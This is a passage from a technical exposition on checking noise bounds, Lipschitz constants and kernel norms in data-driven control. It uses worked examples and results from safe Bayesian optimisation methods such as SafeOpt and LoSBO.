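
If the true θ is 2.2, the noise reached 0.6 at the second measurement and the output at 10 will be 22, which violates the requirement. The bounds 0.36 and 0.5 both agree with the data, and both certify this unsafe input. If the true θ is 2.08, the input is safe, but the bounds in the last two rows fail to certify it. An engineer who wants the certificate can choose any bound from 0.36 to just below 0.52 without contradicting the data, and the three readings cannot show whether any of these bounds is right.

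Later data can show that a bound is too low, because m_N may grow past it, but they can never show that it is too high. If the model class is right, the true parameters remain consistent with every measurement under a bound that is too high. Lauricella and Fagiano make this point about the safety factors in their own method, noting that an empty feasible set shows a factor is too small, but that in a real application one never finds out that it is too conservative.

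A high bound still limits what can be guaranteed. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), which concerns safe control of systems whose state has to be estimated from sensor readings, notes that its guarantee requires valid error bounds and that larger ones shrink the certified safe set. Shakouri and colleagues show that the set of systems consistent with the data has a radius of at least ε/σ, where ε is the assumed bound and σ measures how strongly the experiment excited the system. This minimum is proportional to the assumed bound and applies even if the noise during the experiment happened to be exactly zero.

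### Noise that visits its boundary

More data will shrink the feasible set to a point only if the noise keeps coming close to the assumed bound. In the proportional model, suppose a candidate parameter differs from the true θ by d. At input u, its error is w − du, and a measurement eliminates it only if this error exceeds the bound, which requires w to lie within |du| of one end of its range. If the noise is uniform between −ε and ε, the chance of this is |du|/2ε per measurement, so eliminating the candidate takes about 2ε/|du| measurements. Halving d doubles this number, which explains the fast 1/T rate of set-membership methods.

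Suppose that the noise never exceeds 0.3 but the engineer assumes a bound of 0.5, and that inputs never exceed 3. Any rival value within 0.2/3, or about 0.067, of the true θ then never leaves an error above 0.5, so no amount of data can rule it out. Li, Yu and colleagues prove more generally that with a loose bound the feasible set shrinks at the same rate as with a tight one, but only down to a neighbourhood whose size is proportional to the excess in the bound.

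Noise visits its boundary if it has a positive probability of landing within any given distance of each limit, however small. How often it comes close determines how fast a method can learn. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) describes this with an exponent η, where the probability of landing within a small distance s of a limit is at least a constant times s^η. Uniform noise and Gaussian noise cut off at a fixed limit both have η = 1. The paper studies functions with a slope limit, like the dial's, and uses η to work out when its method should learn faster or slower than its competitors. For linear systems, corresponding results by Xu and Li give an error that shrinks as T^(−1/η). This is only as fast as least squares at η = 2, and slower at larger η, where the noise approaches its limits more rarely.

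When the noise has several components, the classical definition requires the noise to come close to every point on the boundary of its region. Under that condition, Xu and Li could prove only a rate of T^(−1/n) for uniform noise with n components, which is worse than least squares when n exceeds 2. They then showed that the noise only needs to come close to certain faces of the region. For uniform noise in a region with flat faces, such as a box, this restores the 1/T rate. The shape of the assumed region also matters. In a simulation with noise from a disc, the feasible set was smallest when the algorithm used the disc itself as the assumed region, and grew as they replaced the disc with enclosing polygons of 16, 8 and 4 sides.

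All these rates assume random noise. If the error always equals 0.1 times the input, it stays within a bound of 0.3 for inputs up to 3, but no amount of data can distinguish this case from one with no noise and a θ larger by 0.1. *Robust targeted exploration for systems with non-stochastic disturbances* (2024) likewise finds that if we assume only a limit on the disturbance's total energy, the set of parameters consistent with the data does not, in general, shrink as more data are collected.

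### Estimating the bound and adding a margin

Since m_N is too low, engineers who estimate the bound from data usually add a margin to it. Li, Yu and colleagues derive the margin from theory. At each step, their algorithm computes m_N, adds a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, and uses the sum to build the feasible set. They prove that the set contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − 3δ, where the user chooses δ, and that it still shrinks towards a point. In simulations of a Boeing 747, m_N approached the true bound from below, and m_N plus the margin approached it from above.

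The remaining guarantee is weaker and needs more assumptions. Under the original guarantee, the true parameters are in the set as long as the noise never exceeds ε, whatever its other properties. The new one can fail with some probability, and it requires noise that is independent from step to step, has the same zero-mean distribution throughout, and sometimes comes close to its bound. The size of the margin depends on how often it comes close. Suppose that the errors stay below 0.3 except for one reading in 10,000, which reaches 1. A record of 1,000 readings has about a 90% chance of containing no such reading, in which case the data give no reason to set the bound above 0.3. Choosing a margin large enough to cover this case would require already knowing about the rare errors.

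The emptiness check also stops working, because the estimated bound is never below m_N. Lauricella and Fagiano, who also inflate their estimates, suggest checking the result against data from a separate experiment, which makes a contradiction possible again.

Their method for finding the bound relies on the fact that the past affects a stable system less and less over time. They begin with a noise bound near zero and compute the smallest additional error needed to predict the output one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on. At long horizons the influence of noise in past readings fades, so with enough data the additional error levels off at the amount by which the assumed bound was too small. They add this amount to the bound and check that the additional error now tends to zero. They then multiply their estimates of the prediction error by a factor above 1, because estimates from a finite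 record are too low. The theorem behind this requires the data to eventually cover every combination of trajectory and noise that the system can produce.

Multiplying an estimated noise bound by a safety factor may do little good if the estimate is far too low. Novara, Nicolì and Calafiore (2019), in *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces*, start with a slope limit, find the smallest noise bound consistent with it, and multiply that bound by a coefficient slightly above 1. The dial's readings were 1 at x = 0, 0.7 at x = 0.2 and 0.2 at x = 0.5. Under the correct slope limit of 2, these readings are consistent with no noise at all, although two of them contain errors of 0.1. The estimated bound is therefore zero, and multiplying it leaves it at zero. Three readings are far fewer than anyone would use in practice, but the estimate can be too low for the same reason wherever readings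 are sparse relative to the slope limit.

A small margin also does not protect against a wrong model class. If the three input-output measurements came from the offset model with θ = 2.25 and b = −0.425, the output at u = 10 would be 22.1. An engineer who assumes proportionality and raises the bound of 0.36 by 10% predicts an output between 20.7 and 21.0. The engineer would have to raise the bound by about 70%, instead of 10%, for the predicted range to include the true output.

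If engineers can record the noise on its own, for example by pointing a sensor at a known target, they can avoid the problem of fitting a model. *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data* (2026) takes the largest error in N independent noise recordings as the bound. A new recording can have a probability above p of exceeding this bound only if all N recordings fell below a level that each exceeds with probability p, which has a chance of (1 − p)^N. So 100 recordings give 99% confidence that at most 4.5% of new recordings will exceed the bound. Lowering 4.5% to 1% takes 459 recordings, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 4.6 million. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the noise behaves near its limits, but it assumes that the noise has the same distribution in operation as it had during the recordings.

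### Noise with no finite bound

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no finite bound is correct. If its standard deviation is 1, the largest error has a median of about 2.7 after 100 measurements, 3.4 after 1,000 and 5.0 after a million. m_N grows with it, but so slowly that an engineer could easily think it has stopped growing. Slow growth doesn't prove that the noise is unbounded, because bounded noise that rarely approaches its limits produces the same pattern.

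Brändle and colleagues replace the limit on each error with a limit on the average. For a single output, their method keeps every θ for which

*the average of (yₜ − φₜ·θ)² is at most σ²(1 + κ/√N)²,*

where σ is the assumed standard deviation of the noise and κ depends on the permitted probability of failure. Unlike a maximum, an average settles down as data accumulate. If σ is correct, the set converges to the true parameters. If σ is too high, it need not shrink to a point. If σ is too low, the set eventually becomes empty. As with a hard bound, an overestimate therefore never leads to a contradiction.

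They tested this on a simulated oscillator, assuming σ was 1 when its true value was 1.1. Their set became empty, as predicted. Two established methods built on the same false value still produced controllers that looked just like those from correct data. For one of them, the set meant to contain the true system 95% of the time contained it 93% of the time, a small shortfall that the method's output did not show.

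The check needs many measurements to detect a false premise reliably. For Gaussian noise in two dimensions and a 5% probability of failure, the paper's formula gives a κ of about 4.1, so the factor 1 + κ/√N falls below 1.1 only after about 1,700 measurements. Before then, the check will probably raise no alarm even if the premise is false. The set also shrinks slowly, with a guaranteed rate of N^(−1/4) for its radius, compared with N^(−1/2) for the error of least squares.

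This check does not test Brändle and colleagues' assumption that the errors are independent and average to zero. Suppose the errors instead consist of Gaussian noise with the assumed σ plus 0.1 times the input. Least squares attributes the extra part to θ, so the remaining errors have exactly the expected size, and the set converges to a value that is wrong by 0.1 without becoming empty.

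## Smoothness premises: testing Lipschitz constants and kernel norms

Most of the models so far had a fixed list of coefficients, but for many functions, such as the safety margin on the dial, nobody has a formula to fit. An engineer can still assume that the function does not vary too sharply, either by setting a limit on its slope, called a Lipschitz constant, or by limiting its kernel norm, which measures its variation as a whole. Both premises have an exact test, and the calculation that tests the premise also produces the guarantee.

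### The pairwise test for a slope limit

Suppose an engineer has readings y₁, …, y_N at inputs x₁, …, x_N, and assumes that f has slope limit L and that no reading is wrong by more than ε. A function that satisfies both premises exists if and only if every pair of readings satisfies

*|yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ L·|xᵢ − xⱼ| + 2ε.*

The dial example already showed why the condition is necessary. To show that it is also sufficient, we need a function that fits all the readings. Define

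*u(x) = min over i of ( yᵢ + ε + L·|x − xᵢ| ).*

Each reading contributes a V-shaped curve with its lowest point at height yᵢ + ε, and u is the minimum of these curves. Every V has slope limit L, so u does too. At xⱼ, the V of reading j has height yⱼ + ε, so u(xⱼ) is at most that. The pairwise condition implies that every other V is at least yⱼ − ε high at xⱼ, so u(xⱼ) is at least yⱼ − ε. Therefore u is within ε of every reading.

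Milanese and Novara proved a version of this test for nonlinear set membership, which extends set-membership identification to functions without a formula. They require a differentiable function, so their proof takes the midpoint between u and a matching lower curve, the maximum of yᵢ − ε − L·|x − xᵢ|, and rounds off the kinks in that midpoint curve. The rounding needs some slack, so their sufficient condition is a strict inequality. They also proved that the two curves are the tightest possible bounds on f. On the dial, the lower curve after one reading is the earlier bound of 0.9 − |x|.

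If a set of readings contradicts the premises, at least one pair of readings in the set does too. The test therefore needs only a subtraction and a comparison for each pair, and a thousand readings make 499,500 pairs.

The same inequality gives the smallest slope limit that the data allow, which is the largest value over all pairs of

*( |yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2ε ) / |xᵢ − xⱼ|,*

or zero if every value is negative. If the noise bound holds, this number never exceeds the true slope limit, and it can only grow with more data. Huang and colleagues prove that an estimate of this kind converges to the true value under their noise conditions. The subtraction of 2ε is essential. *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (2017) points out that the ratio without it is never too high if the readings are exact, but is likely to grow without limit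 as noisy readings become denser. Two readings of a flat function taken 0.01 apart, with errors of 0.1 and −0.1, would suggest a slope of 20.

As with the dial, noise makes the test weak at short distances. If f falls with slope M between two inputs, a contradiction is certain only when they are more than 4ε/(M − L) apart, and a steep stretch may be shorter than that. Suppose the premises assume L = 1 and ε = 0.1. The margin drops abruptly by 0.1 at one setting and has a slope of at most 1 everywhere else, and the actual errors never exceed 0.05. Two readings a distance d apart, on either side of the drop, then differ by at most d + 0.2, which the premises allow. The test therefore cannot detect the drop, however much data is collected, even though f has no finite slope limit. Novara and Milanese accept this and let their noise term include bounded discontinuities. The resulting bounds then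 apply to the continuous part of f, and the real margin can be lower by the size of the discontinuity.

As with the dial, the data constrain L and ε only jointly. Milanese and Novara use two noise constants, a fixed error and an error proportional to the reading, and compute the smallest consistent L for each combination. The results form a surface that separates falsified combinations of L and the noise constants from unfalsified ones. Choosing a point far above the surface is safer but less useful, because the bounds become very wide. *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates* (Maddalena and Jones, 2020) shows that as L grows, the midpoint between the two bounds approaches a function that repeats the nearest reading.

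### Kernels and the size of a function

A slope limit applies at each point separately, so a function can be that steep everywhere. A kernel norm instead adds up the variation over the whole function.

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. It is symmetric, and it is positive definite, which means that for any distinct inputs x₁, …, x_n and any weights α₁, …, α_n that are not all zero, the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j is positive. The most popular choice is the squared-exponential or Gaussian kernel,

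*k(x, x′) = exp( −|x − x′|² / 2ℓ² ).*

It equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

With the first input fixed at xᵢ, this kernel is a bump centred on xᵢ. The space that a kernel generates, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS, consists of all weighted sums of such bumps and the limits of those sums. If f is the sum of αᵢk(xᵢ, x), its kernel norm ‖f‖ is given by

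*‖f‖² = sum over i and j of αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).*

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Now consider a function built from the bumps at two inputs whose kernel value is 0.9. For the function to equal 1 at the first input and −1 at the second, the weights have to be 10 and −10, because the bumps overlap so much. At the first input, this gives 10 − 9 = 1. The squared norm is 100 + 100 − 180 = 20, so the norm is 4.47. Sharp changes between similar inputs need heavily weighted bumps that nearly cancel, which makes the norm large.

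For the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) on the interval from −1 to 1, the squared norm of a function f is half the integral of f² + f′², plus half the sum of the squared values of f at the two ends. The norm is therefore 1.53 for |x| and 4.50 for sin(2πx), matching a table in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026). Adding another oscillation of the same height and steepness would raise the norm but leave the Lipschitz constant unchanged.

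The two premises are related. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, sets out the known result that

*|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·d(x, x′), where d(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).*

The norm is therefore a Lipschitz constant if we measure distance with the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, d(x, x′) is at most |x − x′|/ℓ, so a norm bound B implies an ordinary slope limit of B/ℓ. A slope limit does not imply a norm bound, because |x| has slope limit 1 but does not belong to this kernel's space. Fiedler also warns that a kernel with a slope limit can generate functions without one. For example, the space of the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) contains functions that are vertical at a point.

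### From a norm bound to an error bound

Suppose first that the readings are exact. Many functions in the kernel's space pass through all of them, and one of these, s, has the smallest norm. If K is the matrix of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) and y is the list of readings, then

*‖s‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y.*

Any other function through the readings has the form s + g, where g is zero at every xᵢ. The norm comes from an inner product with a special property, which is that the inner product of g with the bump at xᵢ is g(xᵢ). Since s is a weighted sum of those bumps, its inner product with g is zero, and as in Pythagoras' theorem

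*‖s + g‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖g‖².*

Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, derive an error bound by asking what would happen if the true value f(x) at a new input joined the data. The smallest squared norm would rise from ‖s‖² to ‖s‖² + (f(x) − s(x))²/P(x)². Here P(x) depends only on the kernel and the positions of the inputs. It is zero at the inputs themselves and largest far away from them. If ‖f‖ is at most B, the new total cannot exceed B², so

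*|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(B² − ‖s‖²).*

Suppose the engineer has one exact reading of 1 and wants to bound the safety margin at a second input, where the kernel value is 0.9. Then s predicts 0.9, ‖s‖ is 1, and P is √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.436. If B = 2, the margin lies between 0.15 and 1.65, so the proof certifies the second input. If B = 3, the range widens to between −0.33 and 2.13, and the proof no longer certifies the input because the margin could be negative.

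*Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues, 2021) computes the highest and lowest values that any permitted function can take at x when the noise in the readings is bounded. The method reduces a search over an infinite-dimensional space to a finite convex optimisation problem without losing precision. In one test with 100 readings and a noise bound of 1, the upper bound averaged 3.0 above the true function when the inputs formed an even grid and 8.0 when they were random. Raising the noise bound to 5 increased these gaps to 9.6 and 19.0.

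Bounds for random noise also depend on the norm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews bounds whose width at x is a standard deviation multiplied by the sum of ‖f‖ and a noise term. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) notes that the literature commonly assumes a known bound B on ‖f‖, although Fiedler and colleagues say such a bound is very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge.

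### The minimum-norm test

With exact readings, the premise ‖f‖ ≤ B is unfalsified if and only if

*√(yᵀK⁻¹y) ≤ B.*

If the inequality holds, s passes through the readings and has a norm of at most B, so it is a permitted explanation. If the inequality fails, every function through the readings has a norm above B, because s has the smallest norm of any such function.

Suppose the readings at two inputs with kernel value 0.9 are 1 and −1. The matrix K has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, so yᵀK⁻¹y = (1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19 = 20, and the smallest norm is again 4.47. This exceeds 3, so the readings falsify B = 3. The error bound gives the same result. After the first reading, B = 3 allowed only values between −0.33 and 2.13 at the second input, and the second reading, −1, is outside that range. In general, a new exact reading falsifies B if and only if it falls outside the error bound computed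 from the earlier readings.

The test has to use the whole matrix K, because checking each pair of readings separately, as for a slope limit, can miss a violation. Fiedler's inequality suggests this pairwise check, and for the readings 1 and −1 it gives the same answer, since 2 divided by the kernel distance of 0.447 is 4.47. But suppose the kernel is exp(−|x − x′|), three equally spaced inputs have kernel values of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.81 between the outer two, and the readings are 1, −1 and 1. The smallest norm is 4.47 for each pair of neighbours and 1.05 for the outer pair, but 6.24 for all three readings together. If B = 5, every pair is consistent with the premise, but the full record falsifies it. Scharnhorst and colleagues note that the time needed to invert K grows with the cube of its size.

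If the readings contain noise of up to ε, the true values c₁, …, c_N can lie anywhere within ε of them. The test then looks for the values that need the smallest norm:

*minimise cᵀK⁻¹c over c, subject to |cᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.*

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly for records of moderate size. Maddalena and colleagues use the same program to fit a function to noisy data. In the example with two readings, the solution moves both values as close to zero as the noise bound allows:

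| Noise bound | Values with the smallest norm | Smallest norm | Premise B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 4.47 | falsified |
| 0.3 | 0.7 and −0.7 | 3.13 | falsified |
| 0.4 | 0.6 and −0.6 | 2.68 | unfalsified |

The data become consistent with B = 3 once the noise bound reaches 0.33. Scharnhorst and colleagues say that the noise bound has to increase if new samples leave the problem without a solution, but the engineer could instead keep treating the readings as exact and either raise B to 4.48 or keep B = 3 and change the kernel. If the kernel value between the two inputs is r, the smallest squared norm of a function that fits the readings is 2/(1 − r), so B = 3 is consistent with the data when r is at most 0.78. Cutting the length scale of the squared-exponential kernel by 36% achieves this. An engineer who chooses the length scale to fit the same data may therefore remove a contradiction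 without noticing it.

### Why finite data give no upper limit

The test can show that a norm bound is too low, but no finite record can show that one is high enough. To prove this, take any input z at which there is no reading. Start with the bump at z and subtract from it the smallest-norm function that agrees with the bump at every xᵢ. The difference, g, is zero at every xᵢ and equals P(z)² at z, which is positive. For any number c, the function s + c·g passes through all the readings, and its squared norm is

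*‖s‖² + c²P(z)².*

We can make the norm exceed any limit, and the value at z as high or as low as we like, by choosing c large enough. Noise only enlarges the set of functions that fit the readings. Scharnhorst and colleagues conclude that without a norm bound, no number of readings can limit the value of f at points where no reading was taken.

A function that differs greatly from s near the readings must have a large norm. In the example with readings 1 and −1 and the squared-exponential kernel, s is zero midway between the inputs and P is 0.037 there, so any function that passes through both readings and equals 1 at the midpoint has a norm of at least 27. Such a function fits the data but violates the bound B = 5.

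A function with a large norm can also pass the test because of where the readings are taken. The function sin(2πx) is zero at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Five exact readings there give a lower bound of 0 on both the norm and the Lipschitz constant, so they are consistent with any B and any L. Under the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), the function's norm is 4.50, and its Lipschitz constant is 6.28. One more reading at 0.25 would raise the lower bounds to 2.02 for the norm and 4 for the Lipschitz constant.

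Scharnhorst and colleagues give a more favourable example, a function made of 25 bumps. After about 40 random exact readings, the smallest norm was almost equal to the true norm, and readings at the peaks and valleys alone gave more than 90% of the true norm. But an engineer who does not know the function cannot tell where its peaks are, or whether a narrow one lies between two readings. Engineers therefore multiply the smallest norm by a safety factor and hope the result is high enough. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes it as an open problem to find a reliable upper bound that is not too conservative.

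If the readings are noisy, even a reading at every possible input would not limit the function's slope. Novara and colleagues point out that an error of the form ε·sin(ωx) never exceeds ε, but its slope reaches εω, which can be as large as we like. Suppose all the readings lie on a flat line and the noise bound is 0.1. The true function could be flat, or it could be a wave of height 0.1 and any steepness, with errors that cancel it. Random errors would be very unlikely to cancel the wave, but the noise bound alone does not rule this out.

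### When the kernel is wrong

A norm bound has meaning only for a specified kernel. Wenzel and colleagues compare three members of the Matérn family, a series of kernels that generate increasingly smooth functions, starting with exp(−|x − x′|). The norm of sin(2πx) is 4.5 under the first kernel, 21.2 under the second and 64.7 under the third, so the premise that its norm is at most B = 10 holds only for the first.

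The length scale matters as much. The bump exp(−x²/2) has norm 1 under the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1. With a length scale of 1.4 its norm is 1.9, and with 1.5 it is not in the kernel's space, so no value of B is correct. A length scale that is too short is less of a problem for the premise, since the norm is only 1.2 at a length scale of 0.5 and 2.7 at 0.1. But P(x) then rises steeply on either side of each reading, so the guarantee gives little information about the inputs between readings.

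Data can give evidence that a function f lies outside the space. Wenzel and colleagues state that f belongs to the space if and only if the smallest norm that fits its exact readings stays below some fixed limit, whatever finite set of inputs we choose. The function |x| belongs to the space of the first Matérn kernel but not of the second, whose squared norm includes the integral of the squared second derivative. A function in the second space that fits readings of |x| has to round off the kink at zero. If the readings are a distance h apart, its slope has to change by 2 over a distance of about h, so its second derivative there is about 2/h and the integral of the squared second derivative is about 4/h. Taking four times as many evenly spaced readings therefore roughly doubles the smallest norm, and enough readings will push it above any assumed bound B.

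Wenzel and colleagues say that such growth is easy to detect. They mean with exact readings on a dense grid, where the growth for |x| is conspicuous. But it doesn't prove that the function lies outside the space, because the smallest norm consistent with any finite set of readings is finite. If the kink at zero were really a tight bend, narrower than the gap between readings, the function could belong to the space, with a very large norm, and produce the same readings.

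The smallest norm consistent with the data can also grow too slowly to notice. Wenzel and colleagues describe the squared-exponential kernel's space as rather small, which is one reason their method leaves this kernel out. The space contains no constant function except zero. Yet if an engineer takes exact readings of the constant 1 at inputs very close together compared with the length scale, the smallest norm of a function that fits them is only about 1.9 after 21 readings and 6.0 after 2,001. A bound of B = 10 would look generous, although no finite bound is correct.

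The space also contains no polynomial other than zero. Maddalena and colleagues used this kernel to demonstrate their error bounds on a quadratic polynomial in two variables, assuming that its norm was at most 196.1. This assumption was false because the quadratic is not in the space. They had obtained the number by fitting exact values of the function and applying a safety factor, so those values could not contradict it.

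A false premise of this kind may do little harm. On a bounded region, the space of the squared-exponential kernel contains functions as close as we like to any continuous function, though their norms may be very large. Suppose one of them, f*, never differs from f by more than δ. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) proves an error bound for this case with random noise. The bound uses the norm of f* instead of the norm of f, and adds δ times a factor greater than 1. It remains useful if some f* has a small norm and a small δ. But the limit on δ is then a further premise, and finite data can't establish it, because f may depart further from f* between the readings.

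Noise can hide the problem permanently. If the assumed noise bound exceeds the largest actual error by at least δ, then f* is consistent with every reading from f. The smallest norm consistent with the data therefore can't exceed ‖f*‖, so it levels off as it would for a function inside the space. If B is at least ‖f*‖, the data never falsify it, and the bounds that Scharnhorst and colleagues compute always contain f*. However, f can lie outside those bounds by up to δ.

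## Guessed kernel norms in safe Bayesian optimisation

Some algorithms for safe Bayesian optimisation need a norm bound before they take their first measurement, although no finite set of measurements can show that the bound is high enough. Bayesian optimisation searches for the maximum of an unknown function in few evaluations, using a statistical model to choose each new input. The safe version must also avoid every input at which the function falls below a threshold h. For example, the inputs might be the settings of a robot's controller, adjusted while the robot runs. The function might then score how well the robot keeps its balance, and a score below h would mean that the robot falls.

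The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. According to Fiedler and colleagues, engineers have applied it and its variants to robot controllers, a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation. The algorithm is meant for cases where a single unsafe query would do serious harm, so engineers have no trial phase to test whether the assumed norm was a good guess.

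### How SafeOpt certifies an input

SafeOpt starts from at least one input that the engineer knows to be safe. After each reading, it applies Gaussian process regression, a standard way of fitting a function with a kernel. The regression gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every input. Apart from an adjustment for noise, σ(x) is the factor P(x) from the error bound for exact readings. The algorithm relies on the inequality

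*|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x), for every input and after every reading,*

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the scaling factor β is large enough. A sufficient value is

*β = B + (R/√λ)·√( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).*

B is the assumed bound on the kernel norm of f, K is the kernel matrix, λ is the regression's assumed noise variance, and R describes the size of the noise. If the noise never exceeds some limit, R can be that limit. The second term accounts for noise, and B accounts for the shape of f between readings. If the true norm is above B, the inequality may fail with probability greater than δ.

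SafeOpt also assumes a slope limit L. It certifies a new input x′ if some input x that it has already certified satisfies

*μ(x) − β·σ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.*

It then queries the certified input with the widest uncertainty interval among those that could be the maximum or could enlarge the certified set.

The assumed norm B largely determines how far the lower bound falls below the estimate. Suppose the algorithm has taken one reading, the kernel equals 1 when an input is paired with itself, δ is 1%, and both λ and R are 0.01, as in most of Fiedler and colleagues' trials. At the measured input, σ is about 0.1 and the noise term of β is only 0.37. With B = 10, the lower bound at that input is 1.03 below the estimate, although the reading is wrong by at most 0.01. The gap is 0.29 with B = 2.5 and 2.03 with B = 20.

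### Unsafe queries from a norm that is too low

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt replaced the formula for β with a heuristic, such as a fixed value of 2, 3 or 4. To test the effect of such heuristics, they generated 100 random functions with a kernel norm of exactly 10 under the squared-exponential kernel. For each function, they simulated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings and checked whether the interval μ ± 2σ contained the whole function. On average, it failed to do so for 27% of the data sets, but the failure rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

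They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, with fresh noise and a random safe starting point each time. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that some inputs were unsafe. With β fixed at 2, the algorithm queried an unsafe input in 2,862 runs. With β from the formula, a stated risk of 1% and an assumed norm of 2.5, it did so in 1,338 runs. With the true norm of 10, it never did. They had computed the slope limit from the true function, so it was valid in all three cases and the difference came from β.

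The two high counts are the worst among the 100 functions. Averaged over all the functions, the share of runs with an unsafe query was 3.95% for the fixed factor and 0.859% for the assumed norm of 2.5. The second average is below the stated risk of 1%, but the guarantee limits the risk to 1% for each function separately. An engineer who tried B = 2.5 on many simulated functions and looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the guarantee held. The engineer's machine has only one function, which could be the one with a rate of 13%.

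Using the right norm with the wrong kernel is also dangerous. In another trial, Fiedler and colleagues supplied the norm of 10 but used a Matérn kernel with four times the length scale of the one that had generated the functions. A function that varies quickly has a larger norm under the longer length scale, so 10 was no longer a reliable bound. They report unsafe queries in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since an average can't exceed the worst case, but either rate is far above 1%.

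### The cost of a cautious guess

An engineer could respond by choosing a very large B. Fiedler and colleagues' results over all 100 functions, with 20 queries per run, show what this costs:

| Setting | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe query | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 88.75% |
| Assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 88.76% |
| Assumed norm 10 (true) | 30.40% | 0 | 82.45% |
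| Assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 76.69% |

Final performance compares the function's value at the input the algorithm selects as best with its true maximum, measuring both from the safety threshold. A run never starts if the algorithm can't certify any input beyond those it was given. This happened in 30% of runs with the true norm and in 68% with twice the true norm. The single-reading calculation above suggests why. With B = 20, the estimate at the starting input has to be about 2 above the threshold before the algorithm can certify even a close neighbour.

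The two settings that broke the guarantee also performed best. An engineer who compares settings by performance and happens not to see an unsafe query will tend to prefer a norm that is too low.

Choosing a "very large" norm also requires some idea of what a normal one would be. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the kernel norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy in the function's high frequencies. Except in trivial cases, they found none that could be used to calculate the norm from realistic knowledge about a machine. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024) are more optimistic, and say in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* that a technique from 2021 can formally bound B. Any such technique has to assume something about the function beyond what the readings show.

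For each input, SafeOpt keeps the intersection of all the uncertainty intervals so far, which could expose a bad guess. If δ is small, an empty intersection is strong evidence against the premises, though it does not disprove them. The published pseudocode has no step for this case. An engineer could add one, and could also run the minimum-norm test after each reading, but neither check is certain to detect a bad guess before the first unsafe query.

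### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy is to leave the kernel norm out of the certificate. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation or LoSBO, certifies x′ if some reading y at an input x satisfies

*y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h,*

where E is a noise bound. This is the same reasoning that certified the dial out to 0.9 after one reading. If both premises hold, every query is safe with certainty, instead of with high probability. The regression still chooses among the certified inputs, but a wrong kernel or a wrong β can now only make the search less efficient.

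In the trials, LoSBO made no unsafe queries, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, higher than any version of SafeOpt. It rarely fails to start because it subtracts only E, which was 0.02 in these trials, at a measured input, whereas SafeOpt with the true norm subtracts about 1. Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true noise bound because noise at a safe input close to the threshold can push the reading below h and trigger a needless emergency stop.

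In the trials, Fiedler and colleagues obtained a valid slope limit by evaluating each true function on a fine grid, approximating its Lipschitz constant and multiplying the result by 1.1. Given that limit and a valid noise bound, the theorem rules out unsafe queries, so the absence of unsafe queries is not evidence that an engineer could find a valid limit for an unknown function. On the dial, with its false slope limit of 1, LoSBO could move straight from 0 to 0.9, where the margin is −0.7. LoSBO isn't required to test the limit with a smaller step first, and it never compares its readings with one another.

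The original SafeOpt requires both a slope limit and a bound on the kernel norm, and LoSBO removes the need for the norm bound. However, LoSBO requires a stronger premise about noise, which must stay within a hard limit, whereas SafeOpt's formula allows Gaussian noise. Engineers who switch to LoSBO from a popular SafeOpt variant that has no slope limit must also add that premise.

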